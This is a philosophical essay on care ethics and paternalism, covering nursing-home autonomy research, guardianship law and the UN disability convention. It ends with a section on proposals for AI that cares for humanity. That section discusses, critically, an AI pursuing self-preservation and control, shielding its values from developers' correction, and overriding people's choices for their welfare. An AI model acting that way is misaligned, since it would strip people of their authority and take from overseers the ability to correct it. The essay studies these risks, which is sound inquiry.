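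Kittay does not require carers to do whatever people ask. She considers a want illegitimate if it is clearly immoral, would harm others or would place unjust demands on the carer. Danger to oneself is not on this list, so the climber's wish seems legitimate. That makes Kittay a firmer opponent of paternalism than Noddings, who also lets carers refuse what they find unwise.

Bennett thinks Kittay and Noddings give too much importance to whether the person cared for recognises the care. Doctors can cure a comatose patient of pneumonia without his ever knowing it, and it would be odd to conclude that nobody had cared for him. Bennett prefers to speak of degrees of care, so that a carer whose efforts go unrecognised can have done well in some respects and badly in others. This seems right as a description of ordinary care, but it gives up what made Kittay's proposal attractive, because a carer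 who ignores a protest could then claim to have cared fairly well.

A more serious difficulty is that people may accept care for the wrong reasons. Noddings mentions recipients of care who do not feel cared for but respond warmly anyway, which she calls "ethical heroism". Silvers describes people who act contented because they cannot risk offending their helpers. The more power carers have, the more reason people have to feign contentment, so endorsement is least reliable where people most need protection.

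Sincere endorsement does not rule out paternalism either, as the contented patient with the placebo shows. Kittay could reply that the patient endorses only the treatment he thinks he received, and that his endorsement should count only if it would survive his learning the truth. This amendment is sensible, but someone, often the doctor, then has to judge what the patient would say if he knew.

Protest can be just as hard to interpret. In *Infinite Responsibility in the Bedpan*, Reynolds (2016) describes a night spent looking after his grandfather, who was half paralysed after a stroke. His grandfather yelled because he needed the toilet, then cried out in pain as Reynolds moved him from the bed to a wheelchair, but Reynolds carried on. Later that night, while Reynolds was cleaning him, his grandfather told him for the first and last time that he loved him. Reynolds accepts Kittay's view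 that care must be completed in the other person, but adds that caring well sometimes means making someone suffer.

His grandfather had wanted to reach the toilet, so the cry was probably a complaint about the pain and not a refusal of help. Cases like this suggest that the person receiving care has to endorse it as a whole, not at every moment. But a carer who is allowed to dismiss a cry as a complaint about pain could also dismiss one that meant stop.

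Kevin Mintz and David Wasserman (2020) reviewed Kittay's book in *Caring for People with Disabilities: An Ethics of Respect*, published in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*. They expected the book to make a major contribution and to provoke controversy among disability scholars. Kittay responded in the same journal.

### An objective standard

Engster rejects the completion standard altogether. In his view, it does not reliably distinguish good care from bad or even protect people effectively against paternalistic abuse. He proposes an objective standard, under which care can be good or bad whether or not the person receiving it endorses it.

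He takes its foundation from *Welfare and Rational Care*. As Chambers explains in *Welfare and Rational Care by Stephen Darwall*, Darwall argues that a person's welfare is what someone who cares for her should rationally want for her. Suppose a mother wants her son to become a surgeon because it would impress the neighbours. His welfare is what she should want for him if she were thinking clearly and cared about him for his own sake, so her actual wish is no guide to it.

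Both mother and son can be wrong about this. In *Darwall on Rational Care*, Joseph Raz (2006) agrees with Darwall that a life can be good for someone who does not think it good. An objective standard can therefore expose abuse that its victims accept. If a nurse keeps an old man drowsy with sedatives because he is less trouble that way, he may be content, but anyone who cared about him should want him awake. An inspector could reach that conclusion without asking the nurse or the old man.

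The standard alone does not prevent paternalism, because the parents in Darwall's broccoli example could meet it and still wrong their daughter. Engster therefore amends Darwall's theory by drawing on care ethicists' work on attentiveness, responsiveness and respect.

Attentiveness and responsiveness keep a carer better informed, which reduces mistakes but gives a carer who is sure no reason to hold back. Respect could give one, but only if it means accepting that the decision belongs to the cared-for person, rather than treating their choosing as another good to be weighed, like the climber's. The reason to hold back would then come from that person's standing rather than from care. A standard that includes both welfare and respect needs a rule for cases where they conflict.

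### An infant and a patient who refuses

A baby may scream when a nurse vaccinates him and then calm down in his father's arms. Noddings counts happy growth and a general glow of well-being as responses to care, so one might say that the baby implicitly endorses the vaccination by thriving afterwards. But he cannot connect the needle with an illness he never catches, and his father is the one who calmed him. If thriving still counts as endorsement, then "endorsement" just means doing well, and Kittay's standard becomes objective. If it doesn't, much of what doctors do for babies is not good care by that standard.

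Darwall's theory handles this case easily. Anyone who cares about the baby should want him protected from disease, and he has no settled way of life that the injection could disrupt.

His reactions are still evidence about his welfare. *What's in It for the Kid?*, an article on severely impaired children who need constant medical care, warns that families can come to see demanding routines as normal, and that well-meant efforts to keep a child alive can push the child's own experience aside. The parents of a girl who stiffens every time someone clears her airway may have stopped noticing. A carer who took Tronto's fourth phase seriously would reconsider whether the girl gets enough out of her days to make up for the procedure.

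Carers may also see a response that is not there. Van der Weele (2025), in *'Why Bother?'*, studied people who look after adults and children with profound intellectual disabilities, and found that doubt about the other person's mind always threatens their work. They hold off this doubt by imagining the person as taking part in ordinary human life. This habit can be valuable, since the young man in Morris's study needed carers who assumed he had something to say. But it can also lead carers to imagine that the person approves of their care.

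Suppose a woman with a badly infected foot refuses amputation, understanding that she will probably die. If the surgeons operate while she protests, they have not given her good care by Kittay's standard. It is less clear whether they have if she thanks them a year later.

If later thanks can complete care, a surgeon who could reliably predict gratitude would be free to operate without consent, just as skilful means gave the best carers the most freedom to deceive. If endorsement has to come first, it amounts to ordinary consent, and the baby, who cannot give it, needs a different rule. The obvious reason for treating the woman and the baby differently is that she has authority over her own body and the baby does not yet, which endorsement alone does not explain.

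Engster's standard leads to the same conclusion. Someone who cares about the woman should presumably want her to live, so only the respect he adds could protect her refusal.

Care ethics does offer her doctor something useful. According to *Centering Care as Normal and Valuable*, empirical studies show that many patients prefer that the physician decide or share the decision, and that patients commonly weigh their caregivers' views. Suppose the woman refuses because she dreads becoming a burden to her daughter. A doctor who asked why, instead of just recording the refusal, could learn this and arrange help at home, and she might then change her mind without anyone overriding her. She might also still refuse, and attentive conversation could then do no more.

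### A person whose wishes the carer has shaped

In the third case, the carer has influenced what the other person wants. Families do this constantly, often because they have to. *Care and choice architecture* studies how relatives help adults with intellectual disabilities make everyday decisions. It combines Kittay's ethics with Thaler and Sunstein's work on how the arrangement of options affects choices, and assumes that these adults often need relatives to set up a choice in a form that suits them.

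Imagine a man who becomes anxious if he has more than two options. Every Friday his sister shows him two pictures so that he can choose what to do the next day. She always shows swimming and bowling, never football, because crowds worry her. After some years he asks unprompted to go swimming. He enjoys it and it keeps him healthy, so the swimming meets both Kittay's standard and Engster's. Yet his sister deliberately kept football from him for his own good, and he will not know what he has missed until somebody else shows him a picture of it.

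Silvers and the philosopher Leslie Francis later proposed that a helper should work like a mental prosthesis, supplying the thinking a person needs to pursue her own idea of a good life. In *Supported Decision-Making*, McCarthy and Howard object that this treats helpers as appendages of another person's will, and argue for a collaborative process that aims to prevent domination. They seem to be right about the sister because, unlike a prosthesis, she has to use her own judgement to pick two pictures. Her brother would gain more from a friend who sometimes chose the pictures than from her trying to have no influence.

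A carer with much greater power over people's wishes could always meet the completion standard by making them accept its care. Sledge, contented after his operation, endorses the humanoids without reservation. We can still condemn what they did by an objective standard, because nobody who cared about him should have wanted his mind reduced to that state.

A better carer than the humanoids would be harder to fault. Suppose it quietly turned the climber's love of mountains into a love of botany, and she went on to have good friends, absorbing work and thirty extra years. She endorses her life, and someone who cared about her could reasonably want it for her. Testing whether the carer is attentive and responsive would not reveal a problem, because the carer produced every wish it now attends to. The only remaining ground for objection is respect for the woman as she was when she wanted to climb,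 and that earlier self can no longer object.

### Carers who need other people

In practice, Kittay's carers are never as free as this one. She points out that people who look after someone totally dependent have less time and energy to look after themselves, so they come to depend on others. In an interview for Careful Thinking's *Disability, dependency, and care*, she describes society as a nest of such relations, in which whoever supports the carer also needs support.

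She has become less sure who should provide support. She once expected the state to be its ultimate source, but now thinks the state should stay "pretty far away from the actual dependency relationships themselves". She is drawn to communities whose members both give and receive care, though she sees their limits. She also describes a tension between insisting on support and keeping those who give it from dominating.

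The carers' own needs provide some protection here, even if the person they look after can do nothing for them. A mother who needs money, sleep and an occasional weekend away has to let other people into the house. One of them may notice that her child stiffens when someone clears his airway, or looks away when he means no. A carer that needed no help would not have to let in anyone who might notice these signs.

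## Guardianship and care homes: what happens when carers decide

Staff in American nursing homes in the 1970s commonly decided when residents got up, washed and ate. Residents could complain, but most could not leave or do much about a nurse who ignored them. The staff answered to employers, families and inspectors, but few human carers look after people less able to resist them. Psychologists who studied these homes found signs that well-meant control weakens the people it is supposed to protect. Over the following decades, lawmakers and campaigners also challenged guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to make decisions for an adult it considers unable to make them.

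### Choices and a plant

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that many care home residents were frail partly because they lived in "a virtually decision-free environment", as they wrote in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They tested this in a home in Hamden, Connecticut, where the administrator held separate meetings on two floors. The administrator told residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could decide things like how to arrange their furniture, and each could have a plant to look after. On the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents. These residents also got plants, but the staff watered them.

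Three weeks later the fourth-floor residents were more alert and active than the others. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, their average happiness rating had risen from 6.31 to 6.65, while the second floor's had fallen from 5.99 to 5.84.

The design was weak. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to the two treatments, so one cheerful nurse on the fourth floor could have produced some of the difference. The happiness figures cover only 45 people, about half of those on the two floors. The fourth floor received a speech, some choices and a plant all at once, and there was no untreated floor for comparison. Choosing may have helped the residents upstairs, or being told that other people were in charge of them may have hurt the residents downstairs.

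The study became famous for its 18-month follow-up, by which time seven of the 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, against 13 of the 44 in the comparison group. Langer and Rodin then published a correction because they had miscalculated how unlikely this difference was. The psychologist Green (2014) reported that the correction lowered the test statistic from 3.14 to 1.74. If the treatment had no effect, a gap this large would occur about 8% of the time. In the correction, Langer and Rodin called the result "only marginally significant", as quoted in McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*

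James Coyne, another psychologist, thinks any effect on mortality was probably spurious. His claim is slightly stronger than the data support. The odds of dying were 2.4 times as high in the comparison group, which would be an enormous effect if it were real, but with only 20 deaths in the study, we can't distinguish such an effect from chance. Even the corrected figure overstates the evidence for an effect, because it treats the residents as though the researchers had assigned them individually.

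Richard Schulz ran a similar experiment with 40 residents of a retirement home, using visits from students. Some residents decided when the students came and how long they stayed. Others could not decide this but knew when to expect a visit. The rest got either unannounced visits or none. Residents who controlled the visits did better than those with unannounced visits or none, but so did residents who merely knew when to expect them.

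The students stopped coming when the study ended. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978), in *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions*, followed the residents for up to 42 months. Those who had benefited declined steeply, while the others stayed much as they were. The decline included people who had only known when to expect their visitors, so the cause may simply have been the loss of company. With about ten people in each group to begin with, the study is too small to settle whether giving people control and then withdrawing it is worse than never giving it. The arrangement was precarious even for the residents who could decide when a student came, because they could not decide whether the visits would continue.

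Later research mostly agrees with Langer and Rodin about well-being, though it seldom tests cause and effect. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 reports covering 2,668 people. Residents who felt more autonomous tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.33, which is fairly large for research of this kind. Feeling controlled was more weakly associated with doing worse (−0.16). These links may partly reflect well-being affecting autonomy, as healthy residents may get more freedom because staff worry about them less, and cheerful people may feel freer under the same rules. The review found only two randomised trials. Support for autonomy reduced residents' anxiety in one and made them more physically active in the other.

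So choice probably does residents some good, but nobody has shown that it keeps them alive. A carer concerned only with residents' welfare would have a reason to let them choose, even if they could do nothing for the carer in return. That reason is limited, though. In Connecticut the administrator decided which choices to give residents, and she could have let them choose furniture and plants while keeping every decision about medicine, money and going out.

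### How help produces helplessness

Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, recorded how 36 residents and 17 staff behaved over 23 days. They noted whether residents did things for themselves, such as washing their own faces, and whether staff encouraged them or took over. Residents acted independently more often than not. But when a resident had just done something for herself, staff were more likely to support dependence than to encourage her to continue.

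Baltes and two colleagues watched six staff members with 48 patients in *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents* (1980). The staff mostly did nothing when patients managed alone, but almost always helped those who acted dependently. A follow-up, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, covered 40 residents over three two-week periods, three months apart. Staff again consistently supported dependent behaviour and did not respond to independent self-care. The pattern was similar for residents in better and worse health, which suggests that staff were not responding only to how much help each person needed.

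A woman in a care home might take four minutes to button her cardigan. An aide with six more people to dress does it for her in twenty seconds and chats to her as he works. When she does it herself, nobody stops to talk, so she lets him do it more often. Her fingers get less practice, and after some months she can't do it at all. By then the aide can truthfully say that she needs his help, whereas the people Silvers described only act helpless to please their helpers.

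This loop undermines the protection better knowledge is supposed to give. An aide who wrongly thinks the woman cannot dress herself could correct the mistake by watching her. But the longer he dresses her, the more accurate his belief becomes. To learn how much ability she has lost because of his help, he would have to see what she could do after a few months without it, and he would have no reason to check if he thought age explained all of the loss. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, a 2026 review, uses "naturalization" for the mistake of attributing to biology what an institution has produced.

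Baltes's observations show how staff responded to residents' behaviour, but the woman's decline is an inference. Residents went on doing things for themselves with little encouragement, and Barton and colleagues suggested that they had their own motives for doing so. Attempts to change how staff behave provide stronger evidence that staff make a difference. Heidelberg University describes a programme that taught staff in homes for older people with intellectual disabilities to notice and encourage what residents could do. Compared with a control group, those residents became markedly more independent and competent in everyday tasks.

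Baltes argued in *The Many Faces of Dependency in Old Age* (1996) that dependence is not always a loss, because it can bring people company and save their energy for things they care about more. If the woman lets the aide do her buttons so that she has the strength to play cards, she is still governing her own life. The problem arises when she has no say in this trade-off or does not know she is making it.

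Morning care has changed little after forty years of such findings. Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *THE SUPPORT OF AUTONOMY FOR NURSING HOME RESIDENTS WITH DEMENTIA*, made 1,815 observations of 55 residents on eight Dutch wards. Staff took over tasks whether or not the resident was capable of choosing, and controlled nearly everything from getting up to breakfast. Lack of time is probably not the only reason. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, interviewed 12 nursing assistants in Hunan, China, and found that training was inconsistent and that residents' own expectations of care affected how much they took part. A carer that never ran short of time would not need to hurry the woman with the cardigan, but it might still do up her buttons because she had come to expect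 it, as some people come to expect a chatbot to make their decisions.

### Working against dependence

Some carers try hard to avoid this. van der Weele, Bredewold and colleagues (2021), in *What is the problem of dependency?*, shadowed staff in Dutch group homes for people with intellectual disabilities. The staff divided eating into small steps so that residents could do at least one of them. One woman could lift a fork but not load it, so staff loaded it for each bite and handed it to her. One carer always gave a resident two soups to choose from, because a longer list made her anxious.

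The staff still overrode people. A resident named Huub got his cigarettes from a box that released two every two hours. His carer, Erik, admitted that Huub would never ask to smoke less, but said Huub wouldn't enjoy wheezing all day either. Another carer, Pauli, doubted that a resident named Ada was ready for her new boyfriend to stay the night. Pauli wanted Ada to reach that conclusion on her own, but planned to advise her to wait if she didn't.

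One resident wanted to quit her job. Her carer, Manuela, thought she needed the stability of a job and kept advising against it. When Manuela explained what it means to make a choice, the woman replied that quitting was her choice, and added, "But you don't approve, right?" Manuela still disapproved, but she gave in because she believed residents should learn that they can choose what they want.

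Nothing in the story suggests that the woman could have punished Manuela for refusing. That counts against the claim that people respect only those who can help or harm them. But Dutch policy had supported Manuela's belief by promoting self-determination for years, and the Ministry of Health had commissioned the study to find ways of limiting "negative experiences of dependency". It is hard to know what she would have done in a system that required her to keep residents in stable jobs.

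Staff also arranged small exchanges. While one carer was rubbing cream into a resident's hands, a colleague suggested the resident return the favour, and she smiled and did so. Erik sometimes watched football in residents' rooms, partly so that they would see him as more than a man who enforced rules. Hume thought just treatment grows out of exchange, but here the carers already wanted to treat residents as equals when they created the exchanges, and they could stop at any time.

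Van der Weele and colleagues conclude that such efforts tighten the relation of dependence, which they call "the paradox of dependency work". A resident who feeds herself one prepared bite at a time needs more of her carer's attention than one whom the carer feeds, and the woman who quit her job had learned from Manuela how to insist on it. If independence means control over help, as Morris says, both women gained some, but more now depended on their having a good carer. The researchers described the carers' reasoning and did not judge how well it worked, so we cannot tell from their study whether Ada felt advised or managed.

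### From best interests to will and preferences

The idea that protection can wrong people reached services for disabled people well before it reached the law. Robert Perske, an American chaplain who had worked in an institution, published *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* in 1972. He had visited services in Scandinavia that let people with intellectual disabilities take ordinary risks at work, in town and in romantic relationships. Perske argued that keeping people from all such risks insults them and leaves them less able to cope with danger. A humanoid with a better idea of welfare could accept the second objection, which is about welfare, but the first would apply even if the protection worked.

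Courts and guardians traditionally asked what was in a person's best interests. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 still uses this standard for adults who cannot make a particular decision, but the decision-maker must consider the person's wishes. Under the Act, an unwise decision does not by itself prove that someone lacks capacity. This keeps a carer from treating a person's disagreement as a symptom, as the humanoids did with Underhill.

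Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, takes a different approach. It recognises that disabled people have "legal capacity on an equal basis with others", meaning that the law must treat them as holders of rights whose decisions have legal force. States must give them the support they need to exercise this capacity, with safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences" and protect them from undue influence. The convention refers to best interests in its provisions on children, but not in Article 12.

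In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention interpreted the article strictly in its General Comment No. 1. It distinguished legal capacity from mental capacity, the ability to make decisions, which varies from person to person. It said that poor mental capacity is never a reason to take away someone's legal capacity. States should therefore abolish systems in which one person decides for another based on best interests, and replace them with supported decision-making, in which helpers explain options, interpret gestures or speak for the person, but the decision remains that person's. If nobody can discover what a person wants despite serious efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation" of that person's will and preferences.

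Suppose a man with severe brain damage can no longer communicate, and his family must choose between a quiet care home in the country and a noisy one in his old neighbourhood. They might choose the country home for his health if they followed a best-interests standard. Under the committee's standard, they should ask what he would want, and if he spent his life in bars and at boxing matches, they should probably choose the noisy home. His family still decides for him, but they have to work out what he would want, and his old friends can dispute their conclusion.

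In practice the two standards can lead to the same decision. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), an English judge considered the case of a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness and a badly infected leg, who refused an amputation although he was likely to die without it. The judge visited him in hospital and found that he lacked the capacity to decide, but ruled that amputation against his will was not in his best interests. The judge gave great weight to the man's wishes and to what he would lose if doctors forced the operation on him. This outcome depended on the judge, and another might have given the man's wishes less weight.

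### The dispute over forced treatment

The General Comment alarmed many psychiatrists. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues replied in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights* (2015) that the committee's reading would endanger rights disabled people already had, including their rights to health, liberty and life. A man with psychosis may believe his food is poisoned and refuse both meals and medicine. If nobody may ever decide for him, he could starve because of a belief that a few weeks of treatment would remove. The critics also feared for people's access to justice, for example if courts could no longer consider a defendant's mental state.

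Defenders of the committee answer that this is how paternalists have always argued. Tina Minkowitz, a lawyer who helped draft the convention on behalf of users and survivors of psychiatry, regards forced psychiatric treatment as a serious violation in its own right. Defenders also object that it is discriminatory, since doctors must let a man with cancer refuse chemotherapy for a foolish reason but may overrule a man with schizophrenia whose reason is no more foolish. That is a strong objection to laws that single out people with a diagnosis, but it doesn't settle what should happen to the starving man. A law could treat everyone alike and still allow intervention when a person, with or without a diagnosis, cannot understand or weigh a decision.

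The psychiatrist George Szmukler, who favours a law of that kind, tried to reconcile the two sides in a 2019 article in *World Psychiatry*. He distinguishes a person's will, meaning their settled values and commitments, from the preferences they express at a given moment. The two usually agree. But a woman with bipolar disorder might write, while she is well, that she wants hospital treatment if she starts giving away her savings. If she later becomes manic and refuses to go, her preference conflicts with her will, and Szmukler would follow her will.

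This works well for her because she stated her will herself. If a man in his first psychosis has never thought about the matter, someone else has to infer his will from the rest of his life, and a doctor who is sure that treatment is good for him may easily conclude that he would have wanted it. Szmukler's distinction is harder to abuse than an appeal to best interests alone, because it requires evidence about this particular man, but the doctor still has the power to interpret that evidence.

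Trials of whether written plans like the woman's reduce compulsion have had mixed results. In England, Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) gave some of 569 people with psychosis the chance to agree a plan for future crises with their clinicians, and found no significant reduction in compulsory admissions. In France, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) ran a trial with 394 people, in which the treatment group could write advance instructions with help from peer workers who had lived with mental illness themselves. Over the next year, 27% of the treatment group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the control group. The two trials differed in too many ways to show that the peer workers caused the better result, though a helper who has been a patient may find it easier to ask what a patient wants.

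There is much less evidence about supported decision-making for people with dementia or intellectual disabilities. Nina Kohn and colleagues warned in *Supported Decision-Making* (2013) that hardly anyone had studied how it works in practice, and that supporters might steer the people they help. Such steering is harder to detect than a guardian's control, because a guardian decides openly and reports to a court, while a decision shaped by a supporter can look like the person's own.

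### Who made carers change

Some people who challenged protective care were under no pressure from those receiving it. Perske had nothing to fear from the residents of institutions, and the old women of Hamden did not force Langer and Rodin to study them. People with power over the weak, or influence over those who have it, sometimes loosen control because they have seen its effects. This is evidence against the bleakest view of carers' motives.

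But the larger changes came when disabled people organised. In 1977 American activists, many in wheelchairs, occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks until the government signed rules against discrimination. Disability organisations later took an unusually large part in negotiating the UN convention, under the slogan "Nothing about us without us", and most members of the committee that wrote the General Comment had disabilities. By then professionals had been able to read Perske for more than thirty years, and many had learned to talk about dignity while leaving guardianship in place.

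The activists could speak, travel, hire lawyers and embarrass politicians, so they were not the most dependent people. But the rights they won apply equally to a woman who cannot speak or leave her bed, because the activists demanded a general rule, not just a deal for themselves. People who cannot exert pressure can therefore benefit when others like them do.

The Netherlands ratified the convention in 2016, but three years later Hoek and colleagues found that staff on dementia wards still made almost all of the residents' morning choices. Staff in the group homes, by contrast, worried about whether they had the right to advise Ada about her boyfriend. The studies used different methods, so they cannot be compared closely, and dementia makes some choices harder. But Ada could also argue with her carers, which many people on a dementia ward could not do. People seem to benefit from a right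 more slowly when they cannot complain about a carer who ignores it.

All of these reforms also relied on someone with power over the carers. The San Francisco activists needed a government that could bind employers and institutions, and the man with the infected leg needed a judge the hospital would obey. If no court or government could overrule a carer, outsiders might still persuade it, as Perske persuaded some of his readers, but only if it was willing to listen.

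## Proposals for an AI that looks after humanity

A court can overrule a hospital, but it might be unable to overrule an AI far more intelligent than any human. Several researchers have therefore asked what such an AI would have to want for people to be safe with it. Many answer that it would have to care about people, but they disagree about what kind of care, and their proposals often leave unclear what would keep the AI from running people's lives.

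### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposes that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her baby. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that any smart AI would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control (Fortune, 2025). An AI has a reason to pursue both whatever its task is, because it cannot finish the task if somebody switches it off. Hinton concluded that people could not keep such a system in check by dominating it. The only case he could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, as quoted by Entrepreneur from CNN.

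Hinton admits that he does not know how to build an AI with maternal instincts, but he argues that the instincts would last. An AI that could rewrite itself could remove them, but according to SaskToday, he thinks most AI mothers would not want to, "because they don't want us to die". In Sina's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026), a Chinese article on his more recent interviews, he compares such an AI to a human mother, who would not turn off her love for her child even if she had a switch for it.

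This is plausible, but the same love would give her a reason to stop anyone else from reaching the switch. Suppose developers got the instinct slightly wrong and made the AI too afraid of accidents. It would then protect that fear from them as well, just as the humanoids protected their directive from Sledge.

The Sina article also raises an objection from evolution. Hamilton's rule holds that natural selection favours helping a relative when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is the share of genes the two have in common through descent, *B* is the benefit to the relative and *C* is the cost to the helper. For a mother and child *r* is a half. For an AI and a human being it is zero, so the article concludes that an AI would have no motive to make sacrifices for people. But the rule describes what natural selection favours, and developers can train an AI towards other things. People also love adopted children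 and dogs. The objection does show that an AI would not acquire maternal love the way mothers did, so developers would need another method, which nobody has yet described.

Hinton offers a mother and her baby as a model of the weak controlling the strong, but the baby's control, though real, is narrow. His crying can get her out of bed at night, but it can't stop her from having him vaccinated. She responds because he is distressed, not because he has authority over her. She decides what he eats, where he lives and who may hold him, and she does him no wrong, because he has no plans of his own for her to respect. The relationship is therefore also the standard example of justified paternalism. A critic quoted in the Sina article asks what people would do if a motherly AI took over their decisions for their own good, and the article imagines it forbidding them to ride motorcycles.

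Comparing people to infants also leaves out that a mother's rule over her child normally ends. The child grows up, and a good mother prepares for it. People might never catch up with a superintelligence, so if it judged them by its own abilities, it could keep treating them as babies forever. The comparison also leaves out the other adults who limit a mother's power. Her relatives tell her when she is overdoing it, and a court can take her child away if she does much worse.

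Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who built the image collection ImageNet, rejected the comparison at the same conference. According to The Digital Speaker's *The Godfather of AI Says Obedience Won't Save Us*, she called instead for human-centred AI that protects people's dignity and agency. Hinton, who puts the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, could answer that people must survive to have dignity. But Li's objection concerns what people should agree to, which does not depend on how strong the AI is. Her reply helps less with Hinton's problem, because it does not explain how people would keep their agency beside an AI they could not control.

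Two Cambridge philosophers, Price and Vold, think a safe superintelligence would have to behave much better than humans do, and they distinguish two problems this raises. The "getting started" problem is how to tell it what to aim for when people are confused about their own ideals. The "destination" problem is that people might lose their autonomy even if it aimed for the right things. Price and Vold picture this loss as "a life in a well-curated moral zoo", with fences so well placed that nobody notices them.

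Their examples of freedoms worth losing are the freedoms to keep slaves, put children to work in factories and smoke in restaurants. Laws against these practices mainly protect other people, so they are not clearly paternalistic. A zoo that only kept its inhabitants from hurting one another might be quite a good place to live. It would become paternalistic if its fences also kept a climber off a mountain for her own sake.

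### Being nicer than Clippy

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) offers a reason to leave such people alone. Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and kills everyone to use their atoms. Carlsmith points out that an AI with a more appealing goal, such as filling the universe with the most efficient possible pleasure, would also have a use for people's atoms. He thinks both AIs lack niceness, which he describes as giving the preferences of others some weight for their own sake. If you woke up among aliens and could kill them all, their wish to live would be a reason not to.

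He then imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they spend their money filling their garages with boxes of paperclips. Few people would think this entitles the neighbours to empty the garages. Jim, who lives down the street, watches trashy television in a drunken haze, and would get more pleasure out of Mozart. Carlsmith calls the wish to improve Jim's evenings a meddling preference, meaning a preference about what people do within a space that is properly theirs.

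Carlsmith writes mainly about how humans should treat AIs whose values differ from theirs, but a paternalist also acts on meddling preferences, out of kindness. He notes that most theories of what makes the world good give no weight to boundaries, because they count welfare wherever it occurs. For the same reason, caring more about Jim would not protect his evenings.

Niceness and respect for boundaries protect people differently. A carer who is merely nice weighs the climber's preference against the danger, and a great enough danger can outweigh it. Respecting a boundary around the climb would give her something close to what Darwall calls authority. Carlsmith wants both, but does not claim to have settled how they fit together.

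Carlsmith thinks a carer may cross a boundary to stop parents from torturing a child in their own living room, and he observes that such interventions are often justified because they prevent another violation. A carer that crossed boundaries only to protect one person from another would leave the climber alone. But Carlsmith also mentions preventing harm and suffering as reasons, and these could justify stopping the climber, who might fall.

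Someone also has to decide where the boundaries lie. Carlsmith admits that this is hard even for property, and a powerful carer could exploit that difficulty. It could stop the climber without using force, by buying the mountain and closing the path. The humanoids did something similar when they had people sign over their homes before locking the doors.

Respecting boundaries has practical benefits among people because it saves them from fighting over every difference. Carlsmith says these benefits often depend on the parties having roughly comparable power. He thinks AIs and humans may, for a time, be evenly enough matched for this to matter. After that, only the AI's ethics would keep the boundaries in place.

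### How much is slight kindness worth?

An AI might need only a little of this ethics. In 2023 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on the forum LessWrong that an AI with goals of its own would kill people for the resources they use. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, disagreed in the comments. He thought an AI might care about people very slightly, and that this could be enough to save them because sparing them would take so few of its resources. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave that light to people and still have nearly all of the Sun's output.

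Soares doubted that slight care would take the right form. An AI might be interested in humans the way breeders are interested in dogs, and prefer an improved version to the ones it found. Carlsmith quotes a similar remark by Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, that niceness is specific to evolved creatures and "won't occur in AIs by default in any way we'd like".

Christiano thought people care a little about actual cows getting what they want, and about not doing anything to them that the cows would find crazy if they understood it. He distinguished this from just liking to have cows around, which cow-shaped objects might satisfy better. He thought an AI might have some of the same regard for the preferences of weak creatures.

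The history of farming gives this limited support. Many people care how cows live, and some pay more for milk because of it. Yet farmers have bred cows for thousands of years to suit themselves, and most cows live under conditions they had no part in setting. Human respect for the preferences of the weak seems to be real but easily overridden by other interests. Soares could add that this respect developed among creatures who had to get along with one another, a condition that an AI's training might not reproduce.

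The argument that an AI needs only a little respect for people's choices, because honouring them would barely interfere with its goals, works best if the AI is mostly indifferent to people. If it wants paperclips, a mountaineer's death doesn't affect its goal, so even slight respect for her wishes is enough to make it leave her alone. An AI that loved her would lose what it cares about most if she died, so the same slight respect would not stop it from interfering. A devoted AI therefore needs much more respect for people's choices than an indifferent one. Hinton's proposal would make the AI more devoted without making it more respectful of those choices.

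### Buddhist compassion as a design

In *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, Laukkonen and colleagues (2025) propose building AI around four ideas taken mainly from Buddhism. Mindfulness would mean that the AI monitors its own reasoning. Emptiness would mean that it treats all its goals and beliefs as provisional, and non-duality that it sees no fundamental separation between itself and others. Boundless care would mean that it tries to relieve the suffering of all beings, and does more as its abilities grow.

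Emptiness, which here means treating one's idea of welfare as open to revision, could restrain a kind carer. The humanoids never doubted that safety was what people needed. An AI that could doubt this might have noticed Aurora crying and reconsidered. Laukkonen and colleagues also warn against "dumb compassion", in which helpers do not understand what causes the distress, or grow attached to seeing themselves as helpers.

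An AI that treats everything as provisional will also treat a rule against paternalism as provisional. One proposed clause makes the relief of suffering "the foundational criterion" for interpreting all the others. An AI that followed it would override a rule that adults make their own decisions whenever those decisions led to enough suffering. Under the same proposal, an AI also has to recognise when some suffering serves a distant aim, as it can in bringing up a child. The AI could then let people struggle and fail, but only when it judged that the struggle was good for them.

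Non-duality is hard to reconcile with Carlsmith's boundaries. He wants a powerful agent to notice where its own affairs end and someone else's begin, while an AI trained on non-duality would regard that line as something minds construct. Laukkonen and colleagues want to make the AI less selfish, so that it has no rival to exploit. They do not want it to confuse its own actions with other people's. Their aim is reasonable, but it does not address paternalism, because paternalists are not selfish. An AI that felt the climber's possible death as its own loss would have one more reason to stop her, as Kittay's affectionate carers do.

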